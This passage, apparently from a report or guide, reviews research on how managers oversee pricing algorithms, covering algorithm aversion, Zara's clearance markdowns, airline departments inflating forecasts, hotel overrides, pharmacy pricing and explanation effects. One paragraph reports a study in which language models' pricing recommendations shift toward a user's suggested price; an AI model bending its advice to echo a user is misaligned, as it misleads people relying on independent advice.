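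The model was more accurate every time. People's errors were 15 to 29 per cent larger than the model's for the students, and 90 to 97 per cent larger for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true of the 741 people who saw both sets of results as a group, even though 83 per cent of them had seen the model do better.

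Confidence ratings from the first experiment suggest why. On a five-point scale, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. People's confidence in themselves fell much less after they saw their own forecasts go wrong, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop was not statistically significant. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. This last finding is only suggestive because it compares separate experiments, but it fits Mitchell's point about managers who feel that the software threatens their position.

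Later writers have often applied the result too broadly. Logg (2019), who studied the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", points out that people cite the original paper as evidence of how often anyone uses algorithms, when it is about what happens after they see one make a mistake. Before seeing any results, its participants were more confident in the model than in the human forecaster.

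The experiments also differ from a pricing manager's job. The laboratory participants were 21 to 24 years old on average, had no information that the model lacked, and had to accept or reject all of its forecasts at once. They also learned the right answer after each practice forecast, which a pricing manager never does. In pricing, the mistakes that damage trust are probably obviously wrong prices, such as a large pack that costs less than a small one.

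Researchers have since found both aversion and appreciation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People modestly preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need to treat each case individually. When either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. This helps explain why the hotel managers, who saw their own market as a special case, could accept that a computer handles more data than they do and still reject its prices.

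The same analysis found more favourable responses to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Managers may likewise rate an algorithm more favourably in a questionnaire than their use of it at work would suggest.

Aversion to algorithms isn't universal, even within one kind of task. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied the information they received about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They showed no systematic preference for the human answers. Antoniou distinguishes people who think an algorithm is less able from people who dislike choosing one. Evidence of good performance might persuade the first group, but there is no reason to expect it to persuade the second.

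*Do managers trust AI?* reports an experiment in which 192 managers in the United States read a scenario with advice from either a human colleague or an AI system. They were more willing to accept the colleague's advice. Managers less inclined to compare themselves with other people were more open to the AI's advice. The scenarios were hypothetical and did not involve real prices. Preferring a colleague's advice counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI's advice is at least as good, and a hypothetical scenario can't establish that.

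### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer industry surveys have more respondents but ask less about beliefs. McGoldrick, in *Optimized to Fail*, summarises research by Breffni Noone and Sherri Kimes based on 194 survey responses and 22 interviews with hoteliers, owners, asset managers, software vendors and consultants. The summary is undated, but the results probably came out in 2026, since Kimes (2026), in *From Operator to Architect*, described them as forthcoming in May. Of those surveyed, 54 per cent regularly override their revenue management system. In an earlier survey by Kimes, cited by Egan and Haynes, 35 per cent of 381 respondents expected analytics to automate hotel revenue management by 2022.

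The 54 per cent may not reflect widespread distrust, because 79 per cent of the same respondents called their technology poorly or critically fragmented, and only 1 per cent said their data were well integrated. If the pricing system has no access to the group bookings in the sales department's files, a manager who overrides it is supplying missing information. The survey doesn't show how many overrides were of that kind.

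Retailers seem to expect a lot from AI but trust it rather little. Revionics, which sells pricing software, surveyed 98 retail professionals with the trade magazine *Chain Store Age* in September 2025. *Retail Pricing Gets Smarter* (Revionics, 2025) reports that 66 per cent of them say AI agents (systems that carry out pricing work on their own) will be essential to staying competitive by 2030. Only 31 per cent say their leaders trust AI to make automated decisions within set guardrails, and 34 per cent say their team has the skills to oversee such agents.

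These answers partly support Spann and colleagues, since respondents who think AI essential see some benefit in it. But they also suggest that ignorance matters more than the earlier survey implied. Only 36 per cent said they clearly understood what return to expect from AI agents, and the most common obstacle to adoption, at 33 per cent, was a lack of education, training or understanding. One respondent wanted to know how much efficiency the technology would bring. A company that sells both the software and help with introducing it has an interest in that finding. The questions also concerned a newer kind of system than most of the 71 pricing managers would have had in mind.

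Opinions may also shift as the systems spread. McKinsey's *The AI advantage in B2B pricing* (2026), based on a November 2025 survey of 419 respondents, reports that use of AI agents is generally under 10 per cent for each pricing activity it covers, and projects a rise to roughly 20 to 45 per cent. None of these surveys compares what managers say about an algorithm with what the same managers do with its prices. A single firm can make that comparison because it can question its managers and has records of their pricing decisions.

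### A procedure for a firm

1. **Choose whom to ask.** Include everyone who can approve or change a price, and the salespeople who have to explain prices to customers. A call for volunteers would attract mainly people with strong opinions. Someone outside the managers' reporting line should collect the answers, using a code that links each person to the pricing records, and the firm should promise not to use them in appraisals.

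2. **Ask for beliefs that the firm can check.** "Do you trust the system?" tells a firm little. It is more useful to ask, "Of the next 100 recommendations you receive, how many will be better than the price you would have set yourself?" Managers should also say whether they think the software uses competitors' prices, knows about local events and learns from their changes. The people who run the system can mark those answers right or wrong.

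3. **Keep different worries apart.** Lost control, opacity, distrust and customers' reactions each need their own question. A further question can ask managers to describe the last recommendation they rejected and why, which often reveals whether they had private information.

4. **Repeat the questions.** Managers should answer before the system goes live, again a few months later, and once more after any mistake that everybody noticed.

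5. **Extract the matching records.** For the same people and weeks, the firm needs each recommended price, the price finally charged, and whether the manager opened the item at all. Where prices take effect by default, an untouched price may mean that the manager agreed with it or that nobody looked. HSMAI's *Impact of Cognitive Biases on Revenue Management Overrides* (2024), a report from a hotel-industry association, also encourages hotels to develop measures of their overrides.

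The firm can then set each manager's estimate beside that manager's adherence. Suppose three managers each receive 100 recommendations and open all of them:

| Recommendations the manager expects to be better | Recommendations accepted | What the gap implies | What to look into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95 | At least 35 accepted without the manager thinking them better | Lack of time, an awkward override screen, pressure to comply |
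| 90 | 55 | At least 35 rejected although the manager thinks them better | Missing data that week, instructions from above, an answer given to please |
| 60 | 60 | No gap in the totals | Whether the manager accepted the right 60 |

The first manager already accepts prices that look wrong, so doesn't need to be persuaded to use the algorithm more. The firm should find out what stops the manager from changing those prices. A training course on the benefits of algorithms probably wouldn't help the second manager, who already believes in them.

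The firm should make the comparison separately for each group of products, because a manager may reasonably trust the system with umbrellas but not with wedding hats. It should also treat small differences as noise. If a manager sees only 20 recommendations a month, two unusual ones change adherence by ten percentage points.

A firm can look for algorithm aversion directly when the software makes a visible mistake. Suppose it misprices umbrellas because of a faulty weather feed. If managers then reject more umbrella prices until someone repairs the feed, they are responding sensibly. If they also start rejecting prices for hats and gloves, which don't use the feed, and rate the whole system lower when asked again, they are probably generalising from one error, as Dietvorst and colleagues described.

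## How managers' roles, targets and workload affect oversight

Managers can believe in an algorithm and still override good prices, because their job draws their attention to something other than what the algorithm maximises. The Spanish fashion retailer Zara gave managers software that chose clearance prices to maximise revenue. Although Zara also paid managers in proportion to the revenue they brought in, they rejected about four in ten of the software's recommendations in countries where the company owned the stores, and more than half in countries with franchises. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) traces many of these rejections to a rule of thumb managers had used before the software arrived.

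### How Zara marked down its clothes

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks, in which prices usually change weekly. One manager per country sets the markdowns, with help from a small committee. Clothes of the same kind that had the same price during the season, such as all basic tops at €19.95, must also have the same price in the sale. That price can't rise during the sale, and it can't drop below the sale price of the tops that used to cost €14.95. If the two groups of tops reach the same price, they form a single price category and share every later markdown.

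Before the software, managers worked from a weekly report of stock, recent sales and how long each category's stock would last at the current rate. They usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale, or if they wanted to merge two categories and have one fewer price to set. Zara set no target for selling stock, but managers generally aimed to clear at least 90 per cent.

Clearing the stock can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 jumpers left and could sell 80 of them at €20 or all 100 at €14. It would take €1,600 at €20 but only €1,400 at €14, so selling the last 20 jumpers costs the shop €200. The manager can see unsold jumpers on the shelf and in the report, but can't see the revenue lost by clearing them in either place.

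The software forecast demand and searched for the prices that would earn the most over the rest of the sale, within the company's rules. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent. Zara extended it to the other countries in stages, finishing in 2012. Managers of company-owned stores had to use it but could override any price, while franchise managers could ignore it. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations without further pressure, given the pilot and the way it paid them.

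### What managers did with the recommendations

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 pricing decisions for 20 groups of women's clothing in seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. To explain why managers deviated from the software's prices, they compared decisions from the winter 2010 sale, before Zara changed the software's screens, and adjusted for country, product group and week. The last two rows of the table show how the probability of a deviation changed.

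| Winter 2010 sale | Company-owned stores (34 countries) | Franchises (22 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |
| For each extra week needed to clear the stock | +0.91 percentage points | +0.98 percentage points |
| For each extra price category in the product group | +2.64 percentage points | −1.50 percentage points |

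In company-owned stores, the average probability of deviating from the recommended price was 39.0 per cent. Relative to that average, each extra week of stock raised the probability by 2.3 per cent, and each extra pricing decision raised it by 6.8 per cent. A manager was roughly 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject the recommended price for a category that would take five weeks longer to clear than another. Managers also moved further from the recommendation when stock was slow to clear, as did franchise managers.

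Many deviations followed the old rule closely. Often the software recommended leaving a price alone and the manager cut it anyway. Across all decisions, the median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was about 20 per cent. Managers who deviated also tended to end up with fewer price categories than the software recommended.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe this as status quo bias, a preference for the familiar. They think the software encouraged it because its designers had modelled the screens on the old weekly reports, which kept stock and speed of sale prominent. Managers could also count unsold stock, whereas the revenue from a different price was only a forecast. They may therefore have kept trying to clear stock, even though their pay depended on revenue.

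The data fit that explanation but don't prove it. The software is also most likely to have overestimated demand for slow-selling clothes, so managers who marked them down may have been correcting a real error. Some managers may have needed the shelf space. The researchers could not observe what each rejected price would have earned, so the study explains when managers deviated better than it shows how much each deviation cost.

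### Why more work had opposite effects

A larger workload might lead managers to hand more decisions to the software to save time, or to fall back on a rule they could apply quickly. At Zara, the old rule also appealed because it reduced future work. A manager who cut the €19.95 tops to €14.95 this week would have one price to set instead of two in every remaining week of the sale. The 2008 pilot had suggested that merging prices so quickly lost revenue, because a wider range of prices earned more.

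Managers of company-owned stores seem to have taken this second route. The more categories they had in a product group, the more often they deviated and the larger their deviations were. Franchise managers deviated slightly less often when they had more categories, though their deviations were no smaller. When they deviated, they too merged categories and cut prices more deeply than the software recommended.

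Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the two groups' working conditions explain the difference. Managers of company-owned stores set prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, among colleagues doing the same job. They may have seen difficult weeks as a chance to prove their worth, and they could see how their colleagues used the software. Franchise managers worked separately, in the companies that ran the stores, and had nobody to impress by working through a long list of prices. They may also have seen the software as a tool particularly for complicated weeks.

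The study can't separate the effect of ownership from the other differences between the groups. Managers of company-owned stores worked in a different place, had different employers and were required to use the software. Franchise managers were also less likely to follow the software overall, so working for a separate business didn't make them generally more willing to delegate.

The franchise result is also less certain than the result for company-owned stores. In *E-Companion to Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca repeated the analysis with several other adjustments for differences between countries. The effect in company-owned stores stayed between about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per extra category. In franchises, the estimated fall was as small as half a point in some versions and no longer statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was clear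 when they were analysed together. The same increase in work may therefore affect managers in different roles differently, but a firm shouldn't count on franchisees to delegate when they are busy.

Busy managers can save effort by merging categories, which overrides the software, or by accepting its prices, which means they no longer oversee it. In neither case do they examine prices more carefully. The hotel managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied also tended to copy recommendations when they were short of time. A firm that looked only at how closely managers followed the software would conclude that those at Zara's company-owned stores interfered too much and those elsewhere cooperated well, when both patterns might be signs that managers had too many prices to review.

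### Two changes to the screen

Zara tried to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue by changing what the software displayed. In summer 2011, the software began showing them the company's main measure of a clearance sale for each product group during the sale. This measure divides the revenue so far by the value of the initial stock at full-season prices. If clothes worth €100,000 at those prices have brought in €45,000, the score is 45.

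A score of 45 means little without something to compare it with, so in summer 2012 Zara added a comparison with the same manager's score for the same product group in the same week a year earlier. A manager who saw 45 this year and 49 last year would know that revenue was behind, even if the stock was clearing well.

Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so no group of managers kept the old screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca therefore compared the change in franchise managers' adherence with the change among managers of company-owned stores. Only the managers of company-owned stores had helped to design the new screens, by giving feedback on the software. The comparison assumes that, without the new screens, adherence would have moved in parallel in both groups.

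Showing franchise managers the revenue score alone had no significant effect on their adherence. Adding the reference point raised their adherence by about 9.5 percentage points, compared with a starting level of 46.4 per cent in winter 2010. Adherence in company-owned stores changed little. After adjustment for experience with the software and the number of stores, it was about 2 points lower after the score was introduced and a further 1.5 points lower after the reference point was added, though the second fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Franchises ended up with roughly the same adherence as company-owned stores.

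The reference point also made franchise managers less likely to cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone, which was the habit Zara wanted to change. The probability of such a cut fell by about 21 percentage points relative to company-owned stores. This drop is better evidence that managers were relying less on the old rule than the rise in adherence is. It also counts against the explanation that any change to the screen would have reminded managers to use the software, since the first change should then have had the same effect.

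Adherence rose most among the franchise managers who had followed the software least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter of managers and 5.5 in the next, did not change in the third, and fell by 4.7 in the highest. Some of this pattern would probably have appeared without the new screen, because people with unusually low or high scores in one period tend to score closer to average in the next.

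The size of the overall effect is also uncertain. When the researchers instead compared each franchise country with a weighted mixture of countries with company-owned stores, they estimated an effect of only 3.9 points. But the mixtures matched the franchises poorly, because almost no country with company-owned stores had adherence as low as theirs. The original comparison would understate the effect on franchises if the new screens also raised adherence in company-owned stores.

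Zara's revenue score was generally higher in winter 2013 than in winter 2010. Adherence was also higher and more uniform across countries, though it still averaged below 70 per cent. The change in revenue is encouraging, but other things, such as the clothes on sale, could also have changed in those three years. The new screens required little change, since Zara kept the same pricing calculation and managers could still override its prices.

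### An airline whose departments share one price

At Zara, the person who overrode a price could at least see what customers would pay, but in a large airline, several departments each supply part of a price and none controls the result. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses two years of data from a large American airline, covering almost 300,000 flights on 470 domestic routes, along with the airline's internal demand forecasts and pricing-system code.

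The network planning department decides where the airline flies, how often, and how many seats each flight has. The pricing department draws up a menu of possible fares with conditions, such as booking 14 days ahead. The revenue management department forecasts demand, and its analysts adjust the forecasts as bookings come in. The software then sets how many of the remaining seats to offer at each fare. Most passengers buy the cheapest fare still available, so the price rises when the software stops offering the lower fares.

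A demand forecast affects prices by changing how many seats the software offers at the low fare. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and two fares, $100 and $200, and the passengers willing to pay $200 book late. The software should keep a seat for one of them if the chance of selling it at $200 is more than one half. If the forecast is for about 40 such passengers, with higher and lower numbers equally likely, it should keep about 40 seats and offer 60 at $100. If an analyst raises the forecast by 15 per cent, to 46, it should offer only 54 at $100.

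The airline's software makes cruder assumptions than a textbook model. It treats each flight as if passengers had no alternative, and it ignores competitors' prices. It also lumps all future demand into a single later period and doesn't account for the fact that it will recalculate the allocation every day. For these reasons, it tends to undervalue a seat that the airline could sell later. The code has hardly changed in 25 years, partly because a full calculation for the whole network would be impossibly large.

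The departments' conflicting inputs make this problem worse. According to the revenue management department's own demand models, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in 98 per cent of cases. At such a fare, demand is so insensitive to price that the airline could earn more by charging more and selling fewer tickets. With an elasticity of −0.8, for example, a 10 per cent fare increase would lose about 8 per cent of passengers but raise revenue by about 1 per cent. When a flight has plenty of empty seats, the software offers the lowest fare even if a more profitable one is on the menu. The pricing team chooses its menu without using the internal demand predictions, Natan told Walsh (2023) in *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*.

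At one airline, revenue management analysts can't remove a fare from the menu, but they can inflate the demand forecast so that the software holds back more seats and closes the cheapest fares sooner. Forecasts exceeded actual demand by 15 per cent on average, with a gap of nearly 25 per cent early in the booking period and about 8 per cent close to departure. Of the fares the airline offered, 38 per cent were too low according to the department's own models.

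According to Walsh, the inflated forecasts cut the number of underpriced tickets by roughly 60 per cent. This probably overstates the analysts' effect, because the 98 per cent figure assumes that every flight offered its lowest fare. The software would have closed some of those fares on busy flights even with accurate forecasts.

One department's decisions can also block or amplify another's. If the pricing department files a $50 fare to match a competitor, but the forecast shows strong demand later, the software may allocate no seats to that fare, so no one can buy it. If the pricing department adds a fuel surcharge just as the analysts raise their forecasts for a busy season, passengers may face a larger increase than either department intended.

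### Why correcting one department doesn't help

Hortaçsu and colleagues used the airline's software and their own estimates of how passengers choose flights to simulate two corrections that someone reviewing the airline's prices might reasonably request. One was for the analysts to make their forecasts accurate, and the other was for the pricing department to remove the fares that are too low.

Removing the low fares alone cut revenue by about 5 per cent and ticket sales by almost a quarter. The pricing department would have been matching its fares to forecasts that the analysts had inflated and that ignored passengers' ability to switch flights. Inflating the forecasts less while keeping the same fares also lowered revenue. Inflating them further would have raised revenue, but a gain of less than 1 per cent would have required increasing the forecasts by more than half.

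The analysts couldn't easily have pursued even that small gain. The airline judges performance partly on revenue and partly on forecast bias, the tendency of forecasts to be persistently too high or too low. An analyst who inflates a forecast to improve prices therefore does worse on the second measure. Hortaçsu and colleagues found no sign that the departments had conflicting goals, since both were trying to increase revenue. Each had adapted to the other's decisions and to the software's weaknesses, and neither could improve results much on its own.

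The researchers also simulated a single decision maker with unbiased forecasts and a calculation that looks ahead properly. On routes with no more than two flights a day, revenue was about 14 per cent higher than under the existing arrangement. This gain comes from both unifying the work and replacing a crude calculation, so an airline that merged its departments but kept the old software should not expect to gain 14 per cent. The figure also depends on a model of demand, and the researchers left out larger routes because the calculation became unmanageable.

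An overseer who sees only one input can easily mistake a useful workaround for an error. A forecast that is 15 per cent too high looks like poor work, but correcting it would make the airline's prices worse. Somebody needs authority to examine the final price and change the menu, the forecasts and the software together. Hortaçsu and colleagues found from job advertisements that all the major American airlines divide the work in this way, as do hotel, cruise and car rental firms, so the problem is unlikely to be limited to one company.

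### What hotel managers say about their overrides

Hotel research has relied more on asking managers about their decisions. In *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2024) combined 20 interviews with a survey of 172 hotel revenue managers. The most frequent biases they identified were anchoring and overconfidence. Managers who anchor start from a familiar number, such as a recent room rate, and adjust too little for new conditions. Overconfident managers overestimate their ability to choose a better price.

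Mohammed and Denizci Guillet also found status quo bias among hotel managers, who kept existing settings when the software recommended a change, especially if they believed the hotel was meeting its targets. Targets can therefore discourage oversight by making the current price seem good enough. Other overrides reflected the manager's position more than judgment about demand. Some managers moved prices towards their competitors' average, and some kept an earlier rate to comply with company policy.

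The researchers report that anchoring sometimes helped, when recent results brought the software's price closer to current conditions, while overconfidence often did harm. These conclusions are weaker than they sound because, as they acknowledge, hotels have no objective measure of whether an override succeeded. Managers therefore have to judge their own overrides, and overconfident managers are the most likely to judge theirs too kindly.

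Interviewers also find it hard to tell bias from useful knowledge. A manager who says "I know my market" may be overconfident, or may have just heard that a conference has moved to another city. A researcher has little basis for deciding which without comparing the manager's price with what happened. Managers can also report only the influences they have noticed.

*Hotel revenue-management forecasting* illustrates this last problem with an experiment on 57 experienced hotel revenue managers. All of them received the same computer forecasts, but each saw one of four screen designs. Managers whose computer responded slowly, as if deliberating, and showed no chart made the smallest adjustments, about half the size of those made by a group with a fast computer. Hardly anyone would list the computer's speed on a questionnaire as a reason for changing a forecast.

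Records of real decisions don't support a general conclusion about hotel managers either. In a dissertation at Leiden University, Koupriouchina examined adjustments to the occupancy forecasts of hotel software and found that their effect on accuracy differed from hotel to hotel. This suggests that a hotel should look at its own records before adopting somebody else's rule, although a better forecast doesn't guarantee a better price.

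One such rule, in the 2024 report, is that managers should override no more than 20 per cent of the software's decisions. *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2025), a set of slides for a hotel-industry class, puts the actual share at more than 40 per cent. Cutting it to 20 per cent would improve prices only if managers gave up the overrides that make prices worse. A manager under pressure to meet the limit might instead drop the ones that take the most work, such as those that require a phone call to find out about a cancelled event.

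### Checks on targets and workload

A firm can start by listing everyone who can change a price or one of its inputs. For each person, it should record what their pay depends on, which figures their screen shows most prominently, what their boss asks about each week, and what the algorithm maximises. At Zara, managers' pay depended on revenue and the algorithm maximised it, but the screen drew attention to stock. The airline's analysts had incentives both to forecast accurately and to inflate their forecasts. A firm with more than one kind of manager, such as Zalando with its category managers and pricing managers, should record these details separately for each kind.

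When the entries disagree, the firm must decide which goal it wants. If unsold clothes cost money to store or take space from the next season's range, the algorithm should include that cost. Otherwise managers will have to correct its prices by hand every week. If the cost is small, the firm should stop asking managers why stock remains and show them revenue beside a useful comparison. It could give the new screen to a randomly chosen half of the managers first, to avoid the difficulty Zara's researchers had in measuring its effect.

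The firm should look for input errors that persist in one direction. If a department's forecasts are too high month after month, someone should ask its analysts how prices would change if the forecasts were accurate. The analysts may be compensating for another department's decisions. In that case, the firm should test changing both departments' inputs on a few routes or products before it demands accurate forecasts from everyone.

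The firm should next count how many prices each person reviews and how much time they have. At the start of the winter 2010 sale, Zara's 20 product groups contained more than 200 price categories. A manager who had to set 200 prices in two eight-hour days would have less than five minutes for each, including any time spent finding out why a recommendation looked odd. The firm should count only the hours that managers spend on pricing, since many also run stores, and should count every price they are supposed to monitor, even those they rarely open.

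A firm can check whether managers override a larger or smaller share of prices as their workload grows. Suppose a manager overrides 20 of 100 prices in a quiet week and 90 of 300 in a busy one. The override rate has risen from 20 to 30 per cent, although the manager has less time for each price. If most of the extra overrides merge prices or apply the same discount to everything, the manager is probably simplifying the job. If the rate instead falls to 5 per cent and the manager approves most recommendations within a few seconds, the manager may be accepting prices without reading them.

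However, busy weeks also differ from quiet ones in other ways. Around a public holiday, a manager may have more prices to review but also know more about demand that the algorithm doesn't, so a higher override rate could be justified. Comparing the same manager's product groups within one week helps, because some groups will have many more prices than others. A stronger test is to move a few product groups between managers at random for several weeks. If a manager's override rate on the groups they already had rises when they take on the extra groups and falls when they give them back, workload is the likely cause, and the firm should reduce the number of prices that manager reviews.

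## What overseers need to know and how to train them

A manager with enough time to review a price still has to recognise a wrong one. Spann and colleagues recommend that firms train managers to understand and monitor an algorithm's output. A competent overseer can state what the algorithm maximises, name its inputs and what it fails to account for, read a demand curve and the uncertainty in a forecast, recognise a faulty price, and judge when to pass a problem on.

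### The skills of a competent overseer

The umbrella shop shows why a manager needs to know the objective. With weekly demand of 100 − 2*p* and a cost of 10 per umbrella, profit is highest at a price of 30. Revenue is highest at 25, but lowering the price from 30 to 25 raises revenue from 1,200 to 1,250 and cuts profit from 800 to 750. A manager who wrongly assumes that the software maximises profit might accept a recommendation of 25 and lose 50 a week. Spann and colleagues point out that sellers on online platforms face this risk. A platform typically earns a share of each seller's revenue and lacks accurate cost figures, so it has an incentive to offer a tool that maximises revenue.

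A manager who knows an algorithm's inputs can tell which local knowledge is worth adding. Mark Billige, head of the consultancy Simon-Kucher, told Spann and colleagues, for example, that firms have plenty of data on competitors' prices but little on quality or value. An algorithm that follows a rival's price may therefore match a discount on a worse product.

Overrides also change the data the algorithm learns from. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) outlines research on this effect by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors. Suppose the umbrella shop normally sells 40 umbrellas at 30. In the week the rival closes, the manager charges 37.5 and sells 55. If the software has no record of the closure, its data show only that sales rose after the price did, and it may underestimate how much customers mind paying more. The manager can prevent this by recording the reason for the override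 in a form the software can use.

Managers who ask a general-purpose language model for a price also need to watch for their own influence on its answer. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026) gave two such models a pricing task to measure how far a user's suggestion can shift their recommendations. A manager who wants an independent recommendation should leave any preferred price out of the question.

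Reading a demand curve means working out how a price change would affect sales and profit. If the umbrella shop raises its price by 10 per cent, from 30 to 33, it sells 34 umbrellas instead of 40, which is 15 per cent fewer, and weekly profit falls from 800 to 782. The manager also needs to know how precise the forecast is. If the likely range was 30 to 50 umbrellas, a week with 34 sales is unremarkable, but if the range was 38 to 42, somebody should investigate. If the pricing screen does not show a range, the manager has to ask the analysts for one.

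A single recommendation can reveal some faults, such as a price below cost, a large pack cheaper than a small one, or a forecast in which sales rise with the price. Others appear only across many prices. Spann and colleagues warn that an algorithm with no data on customers' gender can still reproduce discrimination through patterns in other data, so someone has to compare the prices that different groups pay.

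A manager can correct one wrong umbrella price without help. If 30 products have odd prices on the same morning, a data feed has probably failed, and fixing the prices one by one delays the repair. The manager should instead suspend the algorithm, if authorized, and call the people who maintain it. Managers should also hand over decisions beyond their authority or expertise, such as an exceptionally large contract or a question of competition law.

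### Pharmacy managers and the price of expensive drugs

Managers seem to find demand harder to judge than price. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (Liang, Wang and Li, 2024, *Production and Operations Management*) studied a large Chinese pharmacy chain whose headquarters had set the same prices for every store. From September to December 2018, the chain let the managers of ten stores set prices, within limits, for 48 non-prescription drugs with middling sales and fairly high margins. Part of each manager's pay was a commission on the store's revenue, so managers had a reason to price well.

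The researchers compared these drugs with similar ones that headquarters still priced in the same stores. They matched 71 combinations of drug and store with 67 others, choosing comparison drugs for different ailments so that customers were unlikely to switch between the two groups. They measured how prices and sales in the two groups diverged after the change.

In September and October, managers made no significant changes to prices. In November and December, they raised the prices of expensive drugs and barely changed the prices of cheap ones. The table shows the estimates for these two months. The rows for groups of stores show the change for expensive drugs relative to cheap ones.

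| Drugs and stores | Price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive drugs, all ten stores | +5.7% | −7.5% | −28.7% |
| Cheap drugs, all ten stores | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stores with at most 10 competitors within 1 km | +10.4% | −15.1% | −43.2% |
| Stores with more than 10 competitors within 1 km | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
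| Managers with less experience at the chain | +9.0% | Fell | Fell |
| Managers with more experience at the chain | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

The median of 80 months with the company separated more experienced managers from less experienced ones. Managers with few competitors nearby correctly expected customers to have fewer alternatives, but they raised prices too much. Customers could still go to a more distant pharmacy, buy online or wait.

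The size of the revenue loss is less certain than its direction. A price rise of 5.7 per cent and a 7.5 per cent fall in units would normally reduce revenue by about 2 per cent (1.057 × 0.925 = 0.978), but the estimated fall is 28.7 per cent. The difference may come from how the regressions handle days when a store sold none of a drug. Liang and colleagues did not measure profit, and the effect on profit depends on which revenue figure is right. For a drug that sells at 100 and costs 50, the changes in price and units would raise gross profit by 3 per cent, while a 28.7 per cent fall in revenue at the higher price would reduce it by about a quarter.

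The comparisons between groups of stores are even weaker because only ten stores took part. The chain also tended to give experienced managers larger or newly opened stores, so the stores themselves may explain part of the difference. The managers did not receive recommended prices to accept or reject, so the experiment shows how people use pricing authority but provides less evidence about how well they would correct an algorithm. It also shows the risk of judging such a scheme too early, because a firm that had done so after two months would have found it harmless.

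### What the laboratory follow-ups added

Liang and colleagues suspected salience bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever is easiest to see. A manager can read a price off a label, but has to work out from old sales records how customers will respond to a new one. To test this, they recruited 200 Americans online, kept 190 of them, and asked them to price four products to maximise revenue. Participants could earn a bonus for getting close to the best possible revenue.

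Everyone saw each product's average price and average demand. Half also immediately saw whether competitors were nearby and whether demand was sensitive to price. The other half had to click a button and wait eight seconds for each fact, and could view only one at a time, against a countdown. Those who saw the information immediately raised prices by 3.6 per cent on average, compared with 5.6 per cent for those who had to click.

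Direct display therefore removed about a third of the increase. The experiment can't separate the effect of hiding the information from the effect of the wait, though a slow pricing system would impose both. Participants responded more to the presence of competitors than to the note on price sensitivity, even though the screen explained what sensitivity meant. So a firm can't assume managers will use an elasticity just because the screen displays it.

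In a second experiment, 95 participants priced one product 20 times and saw after each round how much they had sold. Their prices moved towards the best price. When the best price was below their average starting price, they lowered their price by about 0.5 per cent per round, which only partly corrected their initial tendency to price too high. In the third experiment, 99 participants ranked six products by how much they wanted to change the price. Ranking by potential revenue gain paid more, but participants favoured expensive products, as the pharmacy managers had.

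These experiments support teaching managers about demand through repeated practice. However, the participants received an exact answer within seconds, whereas a shop's sales also depend on the weather and chance.

### Whether explanations help

Explaining how an algorithm calculates its advice can make people use good advice less. In *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), 94 per cent of 450 operations management students said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked. When the same class did a stock-planning exercise, students who received an explanation followed the algorithm less often than those who did not.

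Lehmann and colleagues then ran a larger online experiment on forecasting demand. Participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products, made a forecast, received the algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. The researchers measured the weight each person gave the advice. For example, someone who forecast 800, saw advice of 1,000 and revised their forecast to 900 gave the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

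All participants received identical advice. One group learned nothing about its source, another learned that the algorithm averaged the past ten periods, and a third received an explanation of a neural network, a more complex method that learns patterns from examples. Participants who knew about the simple average gave the advice a weight of 37 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent in the group without an explanation. They also ignored the advice more often, in 42 per cent of decisions compared with 23 per cent, and their final forecasts had 21 per cent larger errors. The explanation of the neural network increased the weight people gave the advice.

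Participants rated their understanding of the simple method at 6.36 out of 7, but many thought it too crude for the task. Yet averaging was the best possible method, because demand in the experiment fluctuated around a constant level. When the researchers told participants this in a second experiment, explaining the average no longer reduced its use significantly. A trainer should therefore explain the problem along with the method. The advice was always good, so the experiments don't show whether an explanation would help a manager catch bad advice.

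A field experiment at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, produced a similar result among employees who decide how much stock to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, one was a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales, and the other was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

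Employees accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the simple average. When the simple average produced a surprising number, they made up explanations for it, then overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because people thought they understood the process better than they did. Even where the two algorithms performed about equally well, employees using the simple one ran out of stock more often and sold less.

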